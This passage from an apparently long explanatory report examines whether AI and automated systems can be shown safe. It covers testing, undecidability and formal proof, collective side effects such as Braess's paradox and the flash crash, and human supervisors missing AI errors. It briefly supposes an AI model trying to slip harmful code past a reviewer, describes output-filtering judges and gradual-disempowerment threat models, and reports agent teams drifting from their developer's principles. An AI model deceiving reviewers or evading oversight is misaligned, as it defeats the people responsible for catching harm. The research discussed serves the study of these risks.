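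Staged release tests the system in real use instead. A company starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. After a million uses without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below three per million, but at that rate another 10 million uses could still produce up to 30 failures. This is a reasonable way to introduce a product whose failures are visible, minor and quick to appear. It is much less suitable for a radiation machine, and it would have caught Robodebt's errors only if officials had waited for people's appeals before sending the next batch of letters.

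Prior knowledge of the design can also reduce the number of trials. The 3/*p* rule ignores what engineers know about how the system works, which is usually a good deal. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is close to zero, and assume that otherwise it equals the human rate. By Bayes' theorem, they would need about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same comparison. It also finds that for stricter claims, and for cars that have already had fatal accidents, the distance required is impractically long with or without prior knowledge.

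The calculation is reliable only if the 90% prior confidence is justified, and such confidence can be misplaced. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, for example, was confident enough to announce a 100,000-fold improvement in safety after replacing a switch. Prior confidence needs its own evidence, and the strongest kind is a proof about the design.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Discussions of whether anyone could prove an AI system safe often cite a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either all programs have it or none do.

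To see why, suppose there were a perfect checker. It reads any program, always finishes, and prints "safe" if that program will never delete a customer's files and "unsafe" if it will. Someone then writes a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the checker prints "safe", the program deletes the files. If it prints "unsafe", the program stops without deleting anything. The checker is wrong either way. Programs can read their own code, so anyone with the checker could write this program, and a perfect checker therefore cannot exist. The same argument applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and to any checker, however sophisticated, including a more capable AI model.

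A program can be difficult to check even if it does not refer to itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from four upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test that people could practically run.

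Pérez-Acle also shows that the difficulty depends on the rule. If the rule is never to open the safe, watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but some safe programs can never be confirmed safe this way. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, watching may not show whether the program follows it or breaks it. A customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow, and the next customer might wait forever.

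### What the theorem permits

Rice's theorem is about a checker that handles every program. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, as they routinely do, or build a checker that sometimes gives up. A cautious company could run only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would never run an unsafe program, provided its definition of safety was right, but it would reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives an example of a safe program that such a company must always reject. The program looks for a proof of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A valid proof would make the program open the safe, so no such proof can exist and the safe stays shut.

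A bank or a hospital could do without programs like that. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle arises mainly with programs built to defeat the checker, which ordinary programmers have no reason to write. The result is less reassuring if the programmer is an AI model that may be trying to get harmful code past a reviewer, but the company can still require a proof.

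Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose designing AI systems from the start so that they can be proved to have a desired property. If every basic part has the property, and every permitted way of joining parts preserves it, then any system built from them has it too. They also describe a filter in which a second program, the judge, checks each output of an AI model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the model does.

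The guarantee is real, but most of the difficulty now lies in writing the judge. A judge for the rule "the output must be a number between 0 and 1" takes one line of code, but one for "the email must not mislead the customer" is about as hard to write as the original problem is to solve, as Melo and colleagues recognise. The method also requires the model to stop and produce an output. AI agents decide after each step whether to take another, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps. Approving each step separately would not prevent harm caused by a series of individually acceptable actions.

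Real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check every case, but this is rarely useful. A network with a 300-bit input has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Limiting the check to a fixed period of running time has a similar drawback. One can always find out whether a program breaks a rule within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour and watching, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must take about that long on some of them.

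*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gathers several results from that year that show how hard the general problem remains for AI. Agarwal showed that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that for one type of transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory needed to check even simple properties can grow exponentially. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

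Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always determine whether such a system, if safe now, will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that checking one finite machine gives no assurance about the machines it may turn into, and concludes that a general AI system cannot be given a lasting certificate of safety.

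That conclusion goes further than the theorem if developers are willing to give up some improvements. They could allow a system to change itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version is also safe. None of the accepted changes would violate the property, but developers would lose some harmless improvements because nobody could find the proof. How much they would lose depends on how often useful changes have proofs that can be found, which the theorem does not address.

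Johnson and Butler concluded in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is manageable for aircraft computers only if engineers design the system to allow it. Developers optimised today's large AI models for average performance and did not design them to make such proofs easy. Making the models more capable does not by itself make the proofs easier.

### Where verified software still fails

People have used proved software long enough to see how it fails. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, built it together with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs.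 They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs overall, but no mistranslations in the proved parts of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

They did find errors in the parts around the proof. Some were in the stage that first reads the programmer's code, which Leroy's team had not yet verified. Another involved an instruction on PowerPC processors that has room for only a 16-bit number. The proof was correct, but it relied on a mathematical description of the processor that left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The next program in the chain detected the error and stopped.

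In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in three research systems that coordinate several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, none of which were errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some could crash servers or return wrong results. In one system, data became inconsistent when the network delivered the same message twice. Real networks do this, but the proof was based on the assumption that it would not happen.

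Verified systems can still have bugs, but proof had removed a large class of errors and confined the rest to a small area, the program's assumptions about its surroundings. This helps engineers, because testing is much more effective when it has to cover only those assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote testing tools aimed at that area, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

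### What remains when proofs are cheap

Most software has not been proved correct because writing the proofs takes too much work. The proof of the operating-system kernel seL4, which Klein and colleagues described in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. AI models now write machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the same skill applies to programs. People who rely on such a proof do not have to trust the model that wrote it, because a small, separate program checks every step. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, since the model has to find a proof for only one program at a time, and the programmer can change the code if the model fails.

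If proofs were inexpensive, a company could also verify each update before releasing it, which testing cannot do because the new version has few miles behind it. Proof seems likely to eliminate many faults in conventional software, including coding errors like the ones in the Therac-25. Engineers could also prove properties of the software around an AI model, even if they cannot verify the model. For example, they could prove that an agent's payment software will never transfer more than $100 without a person's approval, whatever the model requests.

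Somebody still has to decide that the limit should be $100 and that it should apply to the day's total rather than to each payment. If it applies to each payment, an agent can spend $5,000 in 50 transfers without violating the proved rule. The checking program confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the company needed. Proving that Robodebt's software did its division correctly would not have made the debts lawful.

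AI could also help with specifications. A model could read a draft rule, look for ways to satisfy it that the people who wrote it might dislike, and describe them in ordinary language. It would easily find the 50 transfers. This would catch many mistakes that people currently discover only after an accident, and it may be as valuable as the proofs. But someone would still have to decide what the rule should require, and the answer may depend on who is consulted. For example, a welfare department and the people who receive its benefits might disagree about what counts as enough evidence of a debt.

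A proof also doesn't establish that its assumptions about the world are true. Engineers on the 737 MAX could have proved that MCAS would push the nose down whenever its sensor reported too steep an angle, and the proof would have held throughout both fatal flights. To prove that the aircraft was safe, they would have needed to make assumptions about how often the sensor gave false readings and how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing needed a simulator to learn that a pilot could take much longer to respond than the time assumed in the official guidance, because this could not be deduced from the software.

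## What side effects would remain if every system did what its user asked?

If testing and proof worked perfectly, every driver, bank and investor could have a system that did exactly what its user wanted. Faulty parts and badly worded instructions would no longer cause harm. Side effects could still arise, though, because the systems would share roads, markets and institutions.

### A new road that makes every journey longer

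In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed, in a paper later translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) works through the original example, which is easier to follow with minutes and bridges added. Six drivers travel from a town to a city. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a highway, while the southern route follows another highway and then crosses another narrow bridge. Crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it. A highway takes 50 minutes plus one minute for every car using it. Three drivers take each route, so each journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

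The council then opens a shortcut from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The shortcut takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each car on it, and lets drivers cross both bridges and skip both highways. Every driver has an app that has exact traffic data and picks the fastest route.

| Stage | Northern route | Southern route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortcut | 3 drivers, 83 min | 3 drivers, 83 min | – |
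| One driver switches | 2 drivers, 82 min | 3 drivers, 93 min | 1 driver, 81 min |
| A second driver switches | 2 drivers, 92 min | 2 drivers, 92 min | 2 drivers, 92 min |

The first driver to switch to the shortcut saves two minutes but puts an extra car on the southern bridge, which adds 10 minutes to the trip for each of the three drivers on that route, bringing it to 93. One of them can then cut that to 92 minutes by switching too, which puts an extra car on the northern bridge. Everyone now needs 92 minutes, nine more than before. No driver can shorten their trip by changing routes alone, since one who left the shortcut would need 93 minutes.

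Traffic can be slower than necessary even when every navigation app works correctly. Braess explains in *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* that an equilibrium, where no driver gains by changing route, need not be the best arrangement for drivers as a group.

The effect depends on how busy the roads are. Nagurney and Nagurney report that in this network it occurs only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89 cars. With fewer cars, everyone takes the shortcut and benefits, and with more cars, nobody uses it. Traffic improved when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990, and again when Seoul closed a main tunnel in 1999. The evidence for these cases is mostly newspaper accounts, though, and some drivers may have stayed at home.

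*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) uses data from sensors that tens of thousands of students in Singapore carried on their way to school. It estimates the "price of anarchy", which is total travel time when people choose their own routes divided by total travel time under the best possible coordination. The estimates were between 1.11 and 1.22, so the lack of coordination had a real but not disastrous effect: at most 10% to 18% of travel time could have been saved.

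### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can react to one another much faster than drivers do. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates shares, wrote the official account of the flash crash, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

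1. At 2:32 p.m., on a nervous day with few buyers about, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of these contracts. Other programs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.
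3. High-frequency traders avoid holding much, so they soon resold, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended with only about 200 more than they had at the start. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. By 2:45:28, offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level that morning. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered.
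5. Many individual shares went on falling. In 20 minutes, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The third step caused much of the damage. If investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then trade another 10,000 among themselves, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

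Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Their programs kept following the same rules as in the previous three days. The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, that "there was no one culprit".

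The crash was not entirely a case of systems doing what their users wanted. The fund presumably cared what price it got, and a program designed to take that into account would have slowed down when buyers disappeared. But the other traders did want to hold little risk, and many small investors had left instructions to sell automatically if a price fell to a certain level. When enough people want to sell at once, some of them will get a terrible price even if every program perfectly reflects its owner's wishes. At least one trader also acted in bad faith, using software that did what he wanted. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a British trader, admitted placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which American authorities said had contributed to the imbalance.

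### Predictions that change their own data

Merton noticed that a forecast can change what it forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this mathematically for models that learn from data. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

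Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the data the world produces once people act on that model. Let ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) be the model's error on a single case *Z*. A model *θ*\* is a stable point if no other model would have predicted the resulting data better:

*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*), with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*)

Retraining a stable model on the newest data therefore gives the same model back.

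Suppose that 5% of a bank's customers would default if the bank treated them all as safe, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk through higher interest. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of its customers default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, but 8.75% default. With further retraining, the figures approach 10%, the stable point, where the prediction matches the outcome. Half of the defaults then happen because of the prediction, but the bank would find no sign in its records that the model is wrong. A later overview with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares a stable point to an echo chamber for this reason.

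A stable model need not be the most accurate one. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, 5% still would, and the average squared error would be 0.05, compared with 0.09 at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never reach one. If each percentage point of predicted risk added more than one percentage point of actual risk, the bank's predictions would rise with each retraining until they reached 100%.

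These numbers are invented, and the actual effect of interest rates on defaults would have to be measured. But the bank got the accurate predictions it asked for, and a more capable model would reach 10% sooner.

### Greater efficiency and greater use

The rebound effect is the extra use people make of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper to run. Suppose a new air conditioner uses half as much electricity per hour, and its owner runs it for 40% longer. Electricity consumption falls by 30% instead of 50%, so the extra use cancels two-fifths of the expected saving. If the owner ran it for more than twice as long, consumption would rise.

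Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler compared the households' electricity bills in a 2014 study. New refrigerators cut electricity consumption by 8%, about a quarter of what earlier analyses had predicted, while new air conditioners increased it. This makes sense because a family runs its refrigerator all day regardless of the cost, but uses its air conditioner more when cooling is cheaper.

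Rebound may not explain the whole result, because some of the old appliances barely worked and some of the new ones were larger or had more features. Most estimates of the rebound effect are well below 100%, so efficiency usually saves energy, but less than engineers expect.

### Whose side effect is it?

The Mexican households wanted cooler homes and got them. The government wanted them to use less electricity, so the extra consumption was an unintended consequence for the government but an expense the families accepted. What counts as a side effect of the programme therefore depends on whose aims we consider. The choice hardly matters on Braess's roads, because all six drivers would prefer 83 minutes to 92. It matters a great deal when a navigation app sends drivers through a residential street, because the drivers intend to be there and the residents would like them to leave.

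AI agents can also serve one party better at the expense of another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Anthropic, compared simulated consultancies with a single agent running on the same model and given the same requests. In the consultancies, agents with different jobs emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The ten business problems came from real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. Other AI models then scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

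On average, the teams did better than single agents at producing the business proposals the client had asked for, but they followed the developer's principles less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale for following the principles. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded cases where an agent refused the job. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem overlooked the wider rules, and when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it.

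The experiment used problems in which profit and principle conflict. Companies have since released more capable models. Human raters agreed only moderately with the AI judges (correlation 0.57), though they found the same gap. The experiment shows that a team can behave worse than one agent built on the same model, but not how often this happens in ordinary business.

### Großmann's case against relying on alignment

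Großmann concludes from results like these that alignment is ill-defined, not generally achievable, and not sufficient for safety even where developers achieve it. Alignment here means making AI systems act according to human intentions or values.

The argument that alignment is ill-defined is mostly conceptual. People's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may help change them. Großmann wants people to choose the target before they see the results, because hindsight can make almost any harm look unintended. They would still disagree about what the target should be. Some philosophers propose that people agree on a fair procedure instead of a set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people would then have to define a fair procedure. The argument shows that "human values" is too vague to serve as a specification, though it doesn't show that a specific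 goal, such as a driver's wish to get home quickly, is too vague.

The claim that alignment is not generally achievable rests partly on the worst-case hardness proofs for programs and neural networks, and partly on experiments in which current training and monitoring methods failed. The proofs do not rule out developers meeting narrow goals, and the experiments do not prove that future methods must fail.

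The third claim would matter even if the first two were wrong. Großmann cites simulations by De Marzo and colleagues in which pressure to conform could push a whole group of agents to the opposite of their default opinion. Another example is software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and the new records bring more patrols. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this cycle can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Großmann also worries about institutions that depend on some tasks being tedious. A public consultation works because few people will write hundreds of comments. If AI agents write them for everyone who asks, each user gets what they asked for, but officials can't read all the comments.

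Großmann admits that none of the cited studies of groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore suggest, but do not quite show, that alignment can fail to carry over from individuals to groups. Braess's example does show this, since it assumes that each app serves its driver perfectly, but a result for six drivers may not hold for a whole society.

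### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society even if every AI system obeyed its user. They think economies and governments serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to competitors that don't. Wages then fall, so consumers have less money to influence what companies make. Governments that rely on taxes from AI companies have less reason to please voters, and automated police never refuse an order. Businesses can then use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

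There is evidence for a few of these steps. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy currently depends on people. States that live on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens. The remaining steps rest on argument. Kulveit and colleagues report no experiment, and the claims that AI will replace people in nearly every role and that the loss would be permanent are forecasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption could be wrong if the upheaval damages the economies that pay for the progress.

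Much depends on whether votes and legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still rely on human officials, police and taxpayers. No state has yet done without them, so past cases aren't enough to settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues write that intervention is still possible, but nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

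### Could a more capable system prevent these effects?

An optimist can reply that these systems cause trouble because each serves one user at a time. A more capable system could forecast their combined effect and propose a toll, an automatic pause or an agreement before anyone was harmed. Such remedies can work. According to Nagurney and Nagurney, tolls worth 30 minutes on each bridge and three on each highway would keep everyone off the shortcut in Braess's network. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses the same network to study whether route recommendations could coordinate drivers. Even Kulveit and colleagues want better tools for forecasting and bargaining, along with AI delegates to represent people's interests.

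Forecasting is harder when people act on the forecast, but it is sometimes possible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can be stable if they meet a demanding standard of accuracy on the data that result from them. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that some problems have no single stable model, and cites a proof that finding one can be intractable even when it exists. Choosing at random among several models avoids both difficulties, but people with identical records can then receive different predictions.

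A stable result can also be a bad one, as it was for the bank's customers. To learn that lower interest would halve its defaults, the bank would have to charge some customers less than it normally would based on its records. A bank can run that kind of trial, but a country can hardly try out an economy without human workers and then go back.

Some remedies need very little forecasting. The exchange's pause in 2010 followed a fixed rule that applied when a cascade of orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, whatever the cause. The E-mini stopped falling within seconds, but the exchange could pause only its own market, and individual shares kept falling. American regulators later introduced automatic pauses for those too, which had side effects of their own. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 such pauses, which made it hard for traders to work out what funds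 holding the paused shares were worth.

Someone must also have the right to impose the remedy. With the tolls on Braess's roads, each driver spends 83 minutes travelling and pays the equivalent of another 33, which is worse than the 92 minutes they spend without tolls. Drivers gain only if the toll collector returns enough of the money. A toll on the shortcut alone, worth slightly more than two minutes, would keep all six drivers off it, so none of them would pay it, but only the road's owner can charge it.

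A navigation company cannot easily do the same job. If it had four of the six drivers as customers and kept them all off the shortcut, the other two would fill it and everyone would still take 92 minutes. If it did the same with five customers, two of them would take 82 minutes and three would take 93, while the driver without the app would take 81. Those three would have good reason to delete the app. A system with authority over every driver could solve the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people use one powerful institution to restrain another, they become more dependent on the first.

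Agreement is easiest when everyone gains, as all six drivers would, and AI delegates could greatly reduce the time and money needed to negotiate. Agreement is harder on the residential street. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain to an efficient result if bargaining takes little time and money and their rights are clear. The residents could pay drivers to stay away, or the drivers could pay residents for the disturbance. Better software can find the price and arrange the payments, but it has no authority to decide whether the residents start with a right to quiet or the drivers with a right to use the street. That decision determines who pays.

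## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

When engineers can't rule out an unwanted effect, they usually assign someone to watch for it. Pilots watch autopilots, doctors check an AI's diagnoses, and programmers approve an AI agent's commands before it runs them. Many laws now require such supervision. It prevents harm only if the supervisor notices an error and can correct it in time.

### The jobs automation leaves to people

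In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make an operator's job harder even as it takes away most of the work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also be unable to tell whether the computer is right. The plant installed it because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

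Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been watching may do the same as the novice. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm may have only seconds.

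These problems get worse as the machine improves, because a machine that rarely fails gives its operator less practice and less reason to monitor it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on operator training. She suggested that a process that is cheap and simple to stop could shut down automatically, and that machines should fail in obvious ways rather than compensate for a developing fault so that operators don't notice it. Operators could stay in practice by running the process by hand for a short time each shift or by using a simulator. Only a reliable automatic response can deal with failures that unfold within seconds. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the process.

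### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes events that seem to illustrate Bainbridge's argument. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and the two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, in the dark.

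The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly safely. The blocked tubes gave false readings for about a minute at most, but the crew never realised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

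Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure at high altitude. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. The equipment made their task harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the cockpit screens clearly stated this. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the readings that trigger the stall warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was needed to escape the stall, could therefore bring the warning back, and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot seems to have raised the nose in response to the returning warning.

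BEA did not consider this crew unusual. It compared 17 similar events and found that those crews also rarely used the procedure and that many doubted the stall warning, but they all survived. Crash investigations examine cases where supervisors failed, while a success, like the third pilot's on the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed, may leave little record.

The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had known for some time that ice could block these tubes. According to BEA, they thought the risk was under control because pilots had a procedure for it, and they did not notice that pilots weren't using it. Relying on the procedure made replacing the tubes seem less urgent, and Air France began fitting a different model only on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

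In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the crash, but in May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors alleged poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts what the public prosecutors argued at the first trial.

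### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Unlike accidents, experiments can show how often supervisors miss errors, because researchers know which errors they planted. Many of these experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's own recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

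Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

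Zwaan and colleagues object that this shows the effect of misinformation, not automation bias. The objection has some merit, because demonstrating automation bias requires knowing whether the doctors could have reached the right diagnosis without the advice, or whether the same wrong advice from a colleague would have misled them less. Comparing good and bad advice from one source can't answer either question. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since a warning about over-trusting computers won't help a doctor who didn't know the answer. The cause matters less to the patient, because the doctors let many of the errors through either way, despite having recent training and being free to disregard the advice.

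A 2026 follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with a traffic-light rating and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit may be small.

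The traffic light was described in the trial as a behavioural nudge, but it also gave doctors new information about which answers were wrong, because its colour came from the average rating of three AI models from other families. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the other models catching the errors. That benefit would disappear whenever all the models made the same mistake, and a green light might then make the doctor less careful.

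### An AI that gradually stops working

In both trials, the advice was about equally unreliable throughout. A hospital also needs to know whether its staff would notice if a good system began to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heartbeat recordings in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They told 48 participants that an AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

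The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. This is a popular remedy for automation bias because it makes people think before they can defer to the AI, but it did not help. In the last block, these participants' final answers were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial judgements had stayed about as accurate as before, so many of them were right and then changed their minds. Their confidence in those judgements also fell during the experiment. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively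 suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

The experiment probably exaggerates some of this. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was broken, which may have confused people instead. The accuracy of a real hospital's AI is unlikely to fall from 90% to zero within 40 patients, but a slower decline would be even harder for a busy doctor to spot.

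How well the supervisors did depends on the comparison. In the first block, people with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they did far better than the AI but worse than people working without it. So the supervisors prevented much of the damage from the broken system, but the hospital would still have done better without it.

A hospital could detect such a failure even if no individual doctor did. Suppose doctors classify 75% of recordings correctly by themselves, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings when it is 90% accurate, and on 75% when it is always wrong. If the hospital logged every first judgement, the change would be obvious after a few dozen patients. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a doctor under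 time pressure to notice a system failing.

### Teachers reviewing a wrong grade

People also leave errors uncorrected when they believe that another person made them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, a checklist listed four of the five answers as correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others, it listed only one as correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too generous. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the proposal came from a colleague or from an AI, and asked what mark the work deserved.

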